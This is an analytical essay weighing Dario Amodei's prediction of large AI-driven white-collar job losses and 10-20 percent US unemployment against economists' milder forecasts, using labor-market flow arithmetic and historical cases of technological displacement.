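# Why AI builders and labor economists disagree about Amodei's job-loss predictions

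## What Amodei predicted and what economists expect instead

AI builders and labor economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate and how soon, and much of their disagreement is about one forecast. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Most forecasters at banks, consultancies and international institutions expect a much milder effect. They think AI will make workers more productive and some people will lose their jobs, but unemployment will rise only a little, then fall as those people find other work.

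In January 2026, *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, an article in the publication Transformer, compared these forecasts and pointed out that US unemployment has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only once on record, during the Great Depression. A country can manage a rise of half a percentage point with the tools it already has, but if the rate stayed in the teens for years, it would have to work out how a large part of its population would live.

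### The two forecasts

Amodei gave the forecast in an interview for *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the news site Axios. He was referring to jobs in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions, especially entry-level ones. The column paraphrases his headline figures but quotes him directly on a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced, "and 20% of people don't have jobs." He therefore paired the upper end of his range with a boom, not with the kind of recession that normally raises unemployment to 10 percent.

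Counted from May 2025, Amodei's "one to five years" runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The start of that period has passed without the rise in unemployment he predicted. The US unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026). The period ends in about three and a half years.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expects AI to add about half a percentage point to unemployment while workers adjust, according to Transformer. In an August 2025 report, the bank's economists wrote that they were "skeptical that AI will lead to large employment reductions" over the next decade.

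Goldman forecasts a temporary increase of half a percentage point over what the unemployment rate would otherwise have been, while Amodei predicts a total rate of 10 to 20 percent, whatever the causes. Starting from 4.2 percent, Goldman's forecast implies a rate of about 4.7 percent. Amodei's implies a rise of roughly 6 to 16 points, which is 12 to 32 times as large as Goldman's. Amodei's prediction also covers a shorter period, five years at most compared with Goldman's decade.

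Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, while Goldman stated what it expects. Someone could consistently think that half a point is the most likely outcome and that 10 percent is a serious risk, so Transformer's opening claim that at least one of the groups is badly wrong does not strictly follow. But Amodei's later wording makes it hard to read his forecast as only a warning about an unlikely disaster.

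### What the terms measure

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The labor force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so anyone who gives up looking is no longer counted in the unemployment rate. Their exit lowers the labor force participation rate, which is the share of adults who are in the labor force. "20% of people don't have jobs" therefore differs from 20 percent unemployment, because people without jobs include retirees and most full-time students, whom statisticians don't count as unemployed.

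This could matter a good deal in judging the forecast. If AI removed half of entry-level office jobs, and many of the graduates who would have filled them stayed in school or stopped looking for work, Amodei would be right about the jobs, but the unemployment rate would understate the loss.

Displacement covers both jobs lost because a machine does the work and openings that would otherwise have existed. In the sequence Axios described, employers first stop creating new positions, then stop filling the jobs of people who leave, and only after that replace existing staff with software. The first two stages involve no layoffs and mostly hurt people who have not started work yet.

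Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, not a measure of jobs lost. A highly exposed paralegal might lose the job, or might keep it and get through twice as many documents. The outcome depends partly on whether the employer uses AI to do tasks in place of a person (automation) or to help a person do them (augmentation).

When Amodei spoke to Axios, Anthropic's own research showed customers using its models mainly for augmentation. His second prediction was that companies would shift toward automation in "as little as a couple of years or less," or around the middle of 2027.

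### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has returned to the subject many times. These are the main statements, in order:

| Date | Occasion | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Interview with Axios | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go and unemployment could reach 10–20%, in one to five years |
| January 20, 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* interview, Davos | Growth of 5–10% a year could coexist with 10% unemployment |
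| January 2026 | Essay | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs, in one to five years |
| May 5, 2026 | Anthropic briefing, New York | If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill it |
| June 2026 | ABC News interview | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; 10–20% unemployment; growth of 5–10% a year |
| November 2026 | Press report | AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level workers within five years |
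| December 2026 | Press report | Job risks may limit how fast the US deploys AI |

Amodei's Davos remarks are weaker than his original forecast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* dates them to January 20, and Chiang published a transcript in *Read With Me*. Amodei called the combination of very high growth with potentially very high unemployment and inequality the "signature" of the technology. He said the combination was "not logically inconsistent at all", but granted that it had never happened. He was arguing that it is possible, and he used only the bottom of the 10–20 percent range. He also expected more jobs in the physical world and fewer in knowledge work, because robotics is advancing more slowly. If displaced office workers do move into physical jobs, unemployment rises by less than the number of office jobs lost.

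A few days later, Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which remains his fullest statement. He repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, but gave no unemployment rate in the section on labor markets. He conceded that AI was likely not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some critics had overlooked the time range and thought he was describing the present.

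Amodei's wording also changed. Recalling the 2025 warning, he wrote that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but later in the same discussion he described the jobs as "disrupted". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a version on January 26 that also uses "disrupt". A disrupted job may still exist with different work, so a prediction of disruption is much easier to satisfy. I would not read too much into one word, but anyone scoring the forecast will have to choose between the two.

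Near the start of the essay, Amodei cautioned that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," and that AI might not advance as fast as he imagines. Despite that general disclaimer, he was more confident about jobs. After describing how farm workers moved into factories and offices, he wrote that things might go the same way with AI, "but I would bet pretty strongly against it." His reasons included AI's speed and the range of mental work it can do.

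The essay also explains the five-year limit. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks at a time. He thought it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. Such a system would be able to do most or all jobs, not just entry-level ones. He set the outer limit at five years because he expected many businesses to be slow to adopt it.

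In May 2026 Amodei seemed to change course. On stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, he said that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. This is the optimists' argument that when work gets cheaper, customers buy more of it and people stay employed. Fortune reported in its headline that he was changing the narrative. But he added almost at once that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption", as Lichtenberg noted in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

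Amodei had already used the arithmetic behind the 90 percent example in January, to describe a middle stage in the mechanization of farming. In that stage, machines do most of the work and farmers prosper by doing the rest. Later, machines do nearly all of it, and farm employment collapses. In New York he focused on the middle stage but did not retract what he had said about the last one.

In June Amodei returned to his original figures. He repeated all of them to ABC News, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), and told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that "no doom is coming" but that he was "still of the same order of concern". Lichtenberg reported that in the same month Amodei argued that large and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic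 income.

Amodei may have said he was as concerned as ever before the New York briefing, not after it. A photograph with Lichtenberg's article shows him giving an interview for Chang's program on April 30, five days before the briefing. If that was the interview in question, the dates don't support the reading that he retreated from his view in May and returned to it in June.

Amodei's latest statements are less detailed. On November 25, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported his warning that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level office workers within five years. On December 7, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported that he thinks job risks may constrain how quickly the United States deploys AI, and that he opposes a pause by the American industry alone. International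 Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) traced the remarks on a pause to a social media post from Sunday, December 6, which is probably also the source of the comment on jobs.

If fear of job losses slows deployment, the losses will come later or not at all, so their absence by 2030 would not show that Amodei had misjudged the technology.

Amodei gave the same figures in May 2025 and June 2026, predicting the loss of half of entry-level jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. His deadline is less firm. If "within five years" restarts each time he says it, the latest date has already moved from May 2030 to November 2031. May 2030 is the fair date to hold him to. He also grew more pessimistic about how long the losses would last. In January he allowed that the labor market might eventually adapt, but in June he suggested that the losses could be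 permanent.

### Two disagreements under the forecasts

Transformer traced the gap between the camps to two questions: how capable AI will become, and how quickly it can spread through the economy.

The skeptics doubt that AI will manage work that requires robust robotics or long chains of independent action, or that takes place in unpredictable physical settings. Kweilin Ellingrud, a director of the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, told Transformer that in large parts of the economy she did not expect generative AI to replace even most of the work for a long time, "if ever". The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that within a decade AI would be ready to take over, or heavily assist, only about 5 percent of jobs. On the other side, Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, objects to forecasts that treat AI as a single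 shock like electricity or the steam engine, because they assume that the technology arrives and then settles. AI has kept improving, he says, "and we don't know where the ceiling is."

Skeptics expect diffusion, the spread of a technology from its makers into ordinary businesses, to be slow. Their favorite example is electricity, whose benefits took decades to arrive because firms first had to redesign their buildings and routines around it. Sensitive work also requires trust, which takes time to earn. Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places, but replies that this "merely" gives people more time to respond, and that startups will either help slow companies adopt AI or take their customers.

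Unemployment would reach double digits by 2030, as Amodei predicts, only if AI becomes highly capable and is adopted quickly. If very capable AI took thirty years to spread, workers and schools would have time to adjust. The transition would be faster than usual but otherwise ordinary if AI spread quickly but stayed at its present level of capability.

Transformer found little disagreement that over the next few years AI will help with some work and automate some, with fewer entry-level hires, some redundancies and pressure to retrain. The camps disagree about whether AI will then remain an assistant or keep improving until it can do essentially all paid work. Early evidence is hard to use because both Amodei and a moderate economist would predict a bad year for graduates looking for office jobs. Transformer suggested two better signals. A sharp rise in unemployment would point toward deeper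 disruption, while a steep drop in investment in AI infrastructure would suggest that fears of total job loss were overstated.

### Who stands where

The contrast between AI builders and labor economists is a useful shorthand that fits the actual people rather badly.

Several economists take very large losses seriously. Anton Korinek, an economics professor, told Transformer that even if new jobs appear, machines will learn them and do them more efficiently than people, which would leave displaced workers "nothing to switch to". People might keep some niches, but at wages too low to live on. Cunningham is more cautious, criticizing other economists' assumptions without forecasting mass unemployment. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said "This may be different" in December 2025 after going over the reassuring history.

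The builders are just as divided. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong." The same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale." Axios reported both remarks in *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. Altman's admission is about the pace so far and leaves open what happens by 2030.

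The News International reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accused executives who say such things of confusing jobs with tasks. As reported, the first criticism doesn't address Amodei's actual forecast, which was about half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs, a far smaller number. The criticism about tasks is more serious, because a machine that does most of the tasks in a job does not necessarily eliminate the job. Amodei's own 90 percent example relies on the same point.

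People at Anthropic hold both views. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later, Lichtenberg reported. His forecast ends in July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's, so both men could be right.

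## What 10 to 20 percent unemployment would take

In November 2026 the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people, 4.0 percent of the labor force, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which republishes the official figures. If the labor force stays at about 170.5 million people, 10 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million unemployed, 10 million more than in November. At 20 percent, it would be about 34 million, or 27 million more than in November. Goldman Sachs's half a percentage point comes to about 850,000 people.

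### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei made one claim about entry-level white-collar jobs and another about the unemployment rate. Whether losing those jobs would produce that much unemployment depends on how many of them there are. The Axios column gave no number, as the writer Robin Sloan complained the same day. In *What do people do all day?*, Sloan (2025) blamed much of the confusion about AI on vagueness over what Americans do for a living.

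Official statistics sort jobs by occupation, not seniority, so any estimate of entry-level jobs needs a stand-in, and the simplest is age. If "white-collar" means management, professional, sales and office occupations, these employed about 102 million people in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers under 25 held 9 million of those jobs, and workers under 35 held 32 million. The under-25 figure leaves out people who start late, such as new lawyers, while the under-35 figure includes many experienced managers in their early thirties. Both include shop cashiers, whom the bureau classifies under sales. Without sales occupations, the figures drop to 6.4 million and 26.5 million.

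The think tank ITIF, which thinks fears of mass job loss are overblown, estimated in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) that entry-level white-collar jobs make up less than 15 percent of the labor force, or about 26 million at most. It did not state how it defined those jobs.

| Definition of entry-level white-collar jobs | Jobs | Half of them | Unemployment rate if everyone affected is still looking for work |
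|---|---|---|---|
| Held by people under 25 | 9 million | 4.5 million | 6.7% |
| ITIF's estimate | 26 million | 13 million | 11.7% |
| Held by people under 35 | 32 million | 16 million | 13.4% |

The last column shows the worst case, in which nobody who loses a job finds another. Even then, unemployment stays below 7 percent under the narrow definition and well below 20 percent under the broad one. Reaching 20 percent would require 27 million more unemployed people, equal to 85 percent of all white-collar workers under 35. The top of Amodei's range therefore requires heavy job losses among senior staff or workers outside offices.

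Unemployment could also reach 10 percent while most entry-level jobs survived, if one white-collar job in ten disappeared at every level of seniority and none of the people who lost those jobs found other work.

In practice, many of the displaced workers would find new jobs. On the broad definition, a 10 percent unemployment rate requires almost two thirds of the 16 million to be unemployed at the same time. On ITIF's estimate, it requires nearly four fifths of the 13 million. Those proportions are high for losses spread over five years, because people displaced in the first year would have had four years to find other work.

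### How job loss and hiring set the rate

The unemployment rate depends on how many people lose their jobs and on how long they then take to find new ones. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. If the unemployment rate *u* is steady, the number of people losing jobs, s × (1 − u), must equal the number finding them, f × u. Rearranging gives:

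u = s / (s + f)

Suppose that each month a quarter of unemployed people find work (f = 0.25) and 1.04 percent of workers lose their jobs (s = 0.0104). Unemployment then settles at 4 percent, and the average search lasts 1/f, or four months. The table shows how far each rate would have to move, with the other held fixed, for unemployment to reach Amodei's range.

| Unemployment rate | Monthly job loss needed, if f stays at 0.25 | Monthly job finding needed, if s stays at 0.0104 | Average search at that rate of job finding |
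|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.04% | 25% | 4 months |
| 10% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 11 months |
| 20% | 6.25% | 4.2% | 24 months |

For unemployment to reach 10 percent, the job-loss rate would have to increase to about 2.7 times its starting level, or the job-finding rate would have to fall by more than 60 percent. Smaller changes in both would also be enough. If the job-loss rate rose by half and the job-finding rate fell by 45 percent, unemployment would settle at just over 10 percent.

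The real flows are close to the example. In October 2026, 1.56 million people went from a job to unemployment, about 0.96 percent of those employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026). In the same month, 1.87 million of the 7.1 million unemployed found work, about 26 percent. The bureau's earlier figures for June to September are similar, with about 0.8 to 1 percent of employed people becoming unemployed each month and 24 to 26 percent of the unemployed finding work.

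With the October numbers, though, the equation gives 3.5 percent, and the actual rate was 4.1. The simple version leaves out people who enter or leave the labor force. In October 1.8 million people started looking for work after a spell outside the labor force, more than the number who became unemployed by losing or leaving a job, and 1.6 million gave up looking. Counting everyone who enters unemployment and everyone who leaves it raises *s* to about 2.1 percent and *f* to about 48 percent, which gives the correct 4.1. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) uses this broader version, and since 2018 its results have had a correlation of 0.98 with the official rate. (The Chicago Fed is one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.)

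The equation also lets us compare Amodei's first claim with Goldman's forecast. ITIF calculated that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would mean losing 2.6 million jobs a year. In the worked example, that raises monthly job loss from 1.04 to about 1.17 percent, and unemployment rises half a point before settling at 4.5 percent. Amodei could be right about the jobs and Goldman right about unemployment, provided displaced workers find new jobs as fast as unemployed people do now.

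If displaced workers took a year on average to find a job, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. To reach 10 percent, the average search would have to last almost four years, which means hardly any of them would have found work by the end of the period.

ITIF considers the loss of 2.6 million jobs a year manageable because employers lay off or fire about 20 million people in a normal year. The two figures aren't comparable, because most of the 20 million move into jobs that already exist or that growing firms create. When AI takes over a job, total employment doesn't recover until someone creates another. For years economists thought the country needed 125,000 to 150,000 additional jobs a month to absorb new workers, as Fortune (2026) noted, which is 1.5 to 1.8 million a year. Replacing the jobs lost to AI would take another 2.6 million a year on top of whatever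 the growing population needed. Economists who expect a mild effect think employers will create those jobs, but Korinek doubts it.

### A hiring freeze can do it without layoffs

Unemployment depends as much on *f* as on *s*, so if employers stop replacing people who leave, it can rise a long way without more dismissals than usual.

Unemployment has already risen by about a percentage point between early 2023 and February 2026, and the Chicago Fed traced almost 80 percent of the rise to slower job finding. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) reports that the share of unemployed people who found work each month fell from 30 to 25 percent between January 2023 and January 2026. That share fell by 30 percent for college graduates but rose for people who had not finished high school. This is unusual because graduates normally find work quickly even in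 a weak market.

AI is one of several possible reasons. The San Francisco economists also list layoffs in technology, management restructuring and cuts to government contracts. The Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* found that hiring has drifted down since at least the mid-1990s, and cited research attributing perhaps half of the broader decline in job turnover to an older and better-educated population.

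Layoff figures would give little warning of a hiring freeze, because a graduate who has never had a job generally cannot file for unemployment benefits. New claims recently fell to 181,000 in a week, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

### How past peaks compare

| Episode | Peak unemployment rate | Time at 10 percent or more |
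|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | About 25% (1933 average) | About ten years |
| Recession of 1981–82 | 10.8% (late 1982) | Ten months |
| Great Recession | 10.0% (October 2009) | One month |
| Pandemic | 14.8% (April 2020) | Four months |

The Depression figures are later reconstructions, because the government did not yet survey households every month. By the standard estimate, unemployment averaged more than 14 percent in every year from 1931 to 1940. That estimate counts people on government work-relief projects as unemployed, and counting them as employed lowers the rate by several percentage points. Transformer says the rate has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only once. That is correct if the ten months above 10 percent in 1982 and 1983 are too short to count as an extended period.

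The two most recent unemployment peaks had different causes. The 2020 peak came from a surge in job losses. During the pandemic shutdowns, a record 17.5 million people went from work to unemployment in a single month, compared with a median of 1.8 million, according to the official series that GuruFocus' *Labor Force Flows Employed to Unemployed, Ages 16+* (2025) republishes. But most of those layoffs were temporary, and as employers called people back, the unemployment rate fell below 10 percent by August.

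After 2007, hiring also fell, and recovery was much slower. The San Francisco Fed found that the monthly job-finding rate dropped by 45 percent between December 2006 and December 2009, while unemployment rose from 4.4 to 9.9 percent. According to the equation, that drop alone would have raised unemployment to about 7.7 percent, so the rest of the increase must have come from people entering unemployment faster. Unemployment then took about six years to return to 5 percent.

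For unemployment to reach 10 percent today with no increase in layoffs, AI would have to depress hiring further than the Great Recession did. The United States has not had several years of 20 percent unemployment since the 1930s, and in Amodei's scenario AI would cause it during an economic boom.

### Job losses that the unemployment rate leaves out

If 10 million people lost their jobs tomorrow and all of them looked for work, unemployment would be 9.9 percent. If half of them gave up looking, it would be 7.2 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 4.3 percent, barely above the present rate.

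Such exits are common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 4.9 million people went from a job to being outside the labor force in October, three times as many as went from a job to unemployment. Many were retiring or going back to school. Another 5 million went from outside the labor force into a job. A hiring freeze would keep many people like them from getting jobs, often without adding to unemployment.

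In November, for example, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment fell by a tenth of a point because the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Rainey added that the labor force had lost a million people in a year, but that figure is misleading. The government updates its population estimates every January without correcting the earlier months, and measured consistently, the labor force grew by 337,000, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

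Lower immigration has a similar effect on the unemployment rate. With few new workers arriving, the economy could lose jobs in the summer and fall of 2025 without the rate rising, according to Dallas Fed research reported by Fortune.

Unlike the unemployment rate, the share of adults who have a job doesn't depend on whether people without jobs are looking for work. It was 59.3 percent in November, and ten million lost jobs would lower it by about 3.6 points. It also falls as the population ages, so economists often prefer the share for people aged 25 to 54, which was 80.7 percent. That measure is less suited to Amodei's forecast because it excludes everyone under 25.

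Employers can also cut hours instead of jobs. If 10 million full-time workers went to half time, the lost work would equal 5 million full-time jobs, but unemployment would not change because statisticians count part-time workers as employed. In November 2025, 1.65 million people wanted full-time work but could find only part-time work, the most since January 2018, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers*.

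Unemployment can also stay lower if pay falls. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models what happens when AI reduces demand for office and professional work. In the model, the more readily wages fall, the fewer jobs disappear. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but fewer than one in five cognitive workers are unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and many people have moved to other kinds of work. The model assumes that people who switch occupations earn the normal wage in the new one immediately. In reality, a laid-off analyst who starts at the bottom of another trade may earn far less, but will still count as employed.

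## What earlier technologies did to employment

Economists who expect displaced office workers to find new jobs rely mainly on history. For more than two centuries, people have warned that machines would put large numbers out of work permanently, and so far they have been wrong. The steam engine, farm machinery and the internet eliminated jobs, yet total employment kept growing. Goldman Sachs wrote in the August 2025 report that Transformer quoted that such predictions "have a long history but a poor track record." A 2023 report from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, described a similar consensus among economists, though it said AI might be a larger challenge.

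### Why the work did not run out

When a machine takes over part of a job, the product takes less labor to make and gets cheaper. Customers may then buy so much more of it that the trade employs as many people as before. If they don't, they have money left over for other things, and the people who make those things get more work. Some of the money goes to new goods and services, which require new skills.

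Weaving is the most dramatic example. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile jobs quadrupled, according to Slate (2013). If each worker put in the same hours, output must have grown about 200-fold (4 ÷ 0.02). Demand could grow that much because cloth had been so expensive that most people owned little of it. Demand for much office work has less room to grow; a company, for example, would still file only one tax return a year if the price fell by 90 percent.

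In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work a machine does is lost to workers. He called this belief the "theory of the Lump of Labour". Economists have since used the name for what they see as the basic mistake in job-loss predictions, and some have accused Amodei of making it.

But the standard reply is weaker than it sounds. David Autor, an MIT economist and a leading authority on how technology changes jobs, points out with Chin and other colleagues in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026) that higher productivity raises the demand for labor in proportion only if workers keep the same share of national income. In the United States, that share has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s. Even if people's wants are unlimited, machines could become the cheaper way to satisfy them.

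### How much of today's work is new

Autor's best-known evidence on this subject comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks people to describe their occupation in their own words. Its staff sort the answers using an index of roughly 30,000 job titles, grouped into a few hundred broader occupations. When enough people report a job that the index lacks, the bureau adds it. It added "technician, fingernail" in the 2000 edition and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in the 2018 edition.

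In *New Frontiers* (2022), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of an index of job titles and discarded new titles that only reworded old ones. The index does not record how many people hold each title, so they estimated this from the share of titles that were new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. By this method, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs.

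Not all of these six in ten people do something nobody did in 1940. A solar electrician is an electrician who knows about solar panels, and restaurants employed wine experts long before "sommelier" entered the index in 2010. The number is probably also too high. For the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues got access to what individual workers had written, and found that 18.3 percent of those surveyed between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about one in three. The error is likely to be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, because workers have had longer to move into those jobs.

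The direct count also gives a rough idea of how fast new kinds of work appear. Spread evenly over five decades, 18.3 percent comes to about 1.8 percent of employment every five years, or 3 million people at today's level. Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would be about 13 million, on ITIF's estimate. At the historical pace, then, new kinds of work could absorb fewer than a quarter of the people affected within Amodei's five years, and the rest would need jobs of kinds that already exist. (New titles do not really fill at an even rate, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

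People under 30 are the most likely to do new work, and workers with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than similar workers who stopped at high school. Recent graduates were therefore well placed in earlier transitions, whereas Amodei expects AI to hurt them first.

The 2022 paper by Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and of the tasks its workers perform. Patents that resembled the products tended to create demand for workers, while patents that resembled the tasks tended to reduce it. The negative effect appears to have grown stronger since 1980 while the positive effect has not. This weakens the optimists' case, although the researchers caution that their measures are too coarse to be sure. Their data stop in 2018, before chatbots came into wide use.

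### Farms, bank branches and factories

Farming is the largest case. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, Amodei writes, and 1 to 2 percent of the workforce can now do what used to take most of it. The shift caused no lasting mass unemployment, but it took generations. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farming's share of employment fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 21.5 percent in 1930 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Even from 1900 to 1930, when the decline was faster, the share fell only about two thirds of a percentage point a year. The number of farm workers barely fell in those decades, and the share dropped largely because farmers' children took other jobs. ITIF estimates that Amodei's forecast implies job losses of 1.5 percent of the labor force a year, more than twice farming's pace then, and many of those losses would fall on people just starting out.

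Cash machines, a favorite modern example, took over much of a bank teller's routine work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The economist James Bessen pieced together the data from scattered sources (Conversable Economist, 2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, according to the investment firm Finch Capital. That works out to 7 percent fewer tellers in cities (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches almost made up for the smaller staffs.

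The number of US bank tellers grew from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000, according to the economics site Econlife. Total US employment grew by about 27 percent over the same years, so tellers' share of the workforce was already shrinking.

Then the number of bank tellers fell sharply. The University of Michigan puts it at about 600,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Tellers* lists 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035.

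| Year | US bank tellers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 | University of Michigan |
| 1985 | 500,000 | Econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | Econlife |
| 2010 | About 600,000 | University of Michigan |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

These counts may not come from the same series, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the reason for it is clearer. Cash machines took over a task inside the branch, while online banking removed the need to visit the branch. Even so, there were still slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, according to Brookings. An economist in 2010 would have had forty years of evidence that automation was not reducing the number of tellers.

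The bureau also expects about 26,800 openings for tellers every year, all to replace people who leave. An occupation with that much turnover can shrink by 13 percent in a decade with few or no layoffs.

Factory electrification is the main evidence that a powerful technology can take decades to yield its benefits. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until around 1920, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David.

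A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the belts, which saved them little. The big gains came once every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings, but few wanted to tear down a factory that still ran. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before.

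When the gains from electrification arrived, factory employment stopped growing. Manufacturers employed about as many people in 1929 as in 1919, although their output grew by more than half. The additional jobs came from other industries. Electrification is good evidence for a long delay, but that delay came from the need to rebuild factories. A firm can install AI on computers it already owns, and only data on current adoption can show whether reorganizing an office takes as long as rebuilding a factory.

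### Workers who did not recover

The industry in which jobs quadrupled also went through one of the worst transitions on record. British handloom weavers were skilled workers, many with their own small workshops, and after 1815 factories quickly put them out of business. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising, even as productivity surged. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 percent. Historians still argue about how slowly wages grew. On Allen's figures, wages grew faster than output after 1840, but many of the original weavers had died by then.

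American telephone operators are a closer match for entry-level office workers, because most were young women, often in their first job. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T switched one city after another to mechanical exchanges, and Autor and colleagues report that the number of operators in those cities fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the next generation of young women was just as likely to have a job, because offices needed more secretaries and restaurants more staff. But ten years after the switch, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

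This outcome is reassuring about the unemployment rate but much less so about the people who held the jobs. It also depended on other employers wanting typists and secretaries at the time.

Chinese import competition shows what can happen when jobs disappear quickly. Trade is not a technology, but a worker whose factory closes has the same problem whichever is the cause. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and three co-authors estimated that imports from China eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including the effects on suppliers and local businesses. That is less than a fifth of the 13 million in Amodei's scenario, and the losses were spread over more than twice as long.

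Imports stopped gaining market share around 2010, but in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the affected areas still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. The fall in the share of adults with jobs equaled about 86 percent of the manufacturing job loss, so other industries had replaced very few of the lost jobs. Later research by the three economists and two colleagues found that total employment in these places recovered after 2010, but that most of the new jobs went to immigrants and to people who had been children when the factories closed.

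New kinds of work did not make up for the lost jobs either. Autor and colleagues found that Chinese competition slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit. VoxEU's *The Geography and Determinants of ‘New Work’ in the United States* (2024) reports that places with a better-educated workforce were better at creating new work after such shocks. This gives some hope for office workers, who are more educated than the average factory worker and mostly live in larger cities. But a laid-off furniture maker could in principle move to a city where employers were hiring, while AI would affect office jobs in every city at the same time.

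### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei accepts most of this history and agrees that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. But in his January 2026 essay, he gives four reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same course: speed, cognitive breadth, "slicing by cognitive ability" and the ability to fill in gaps.

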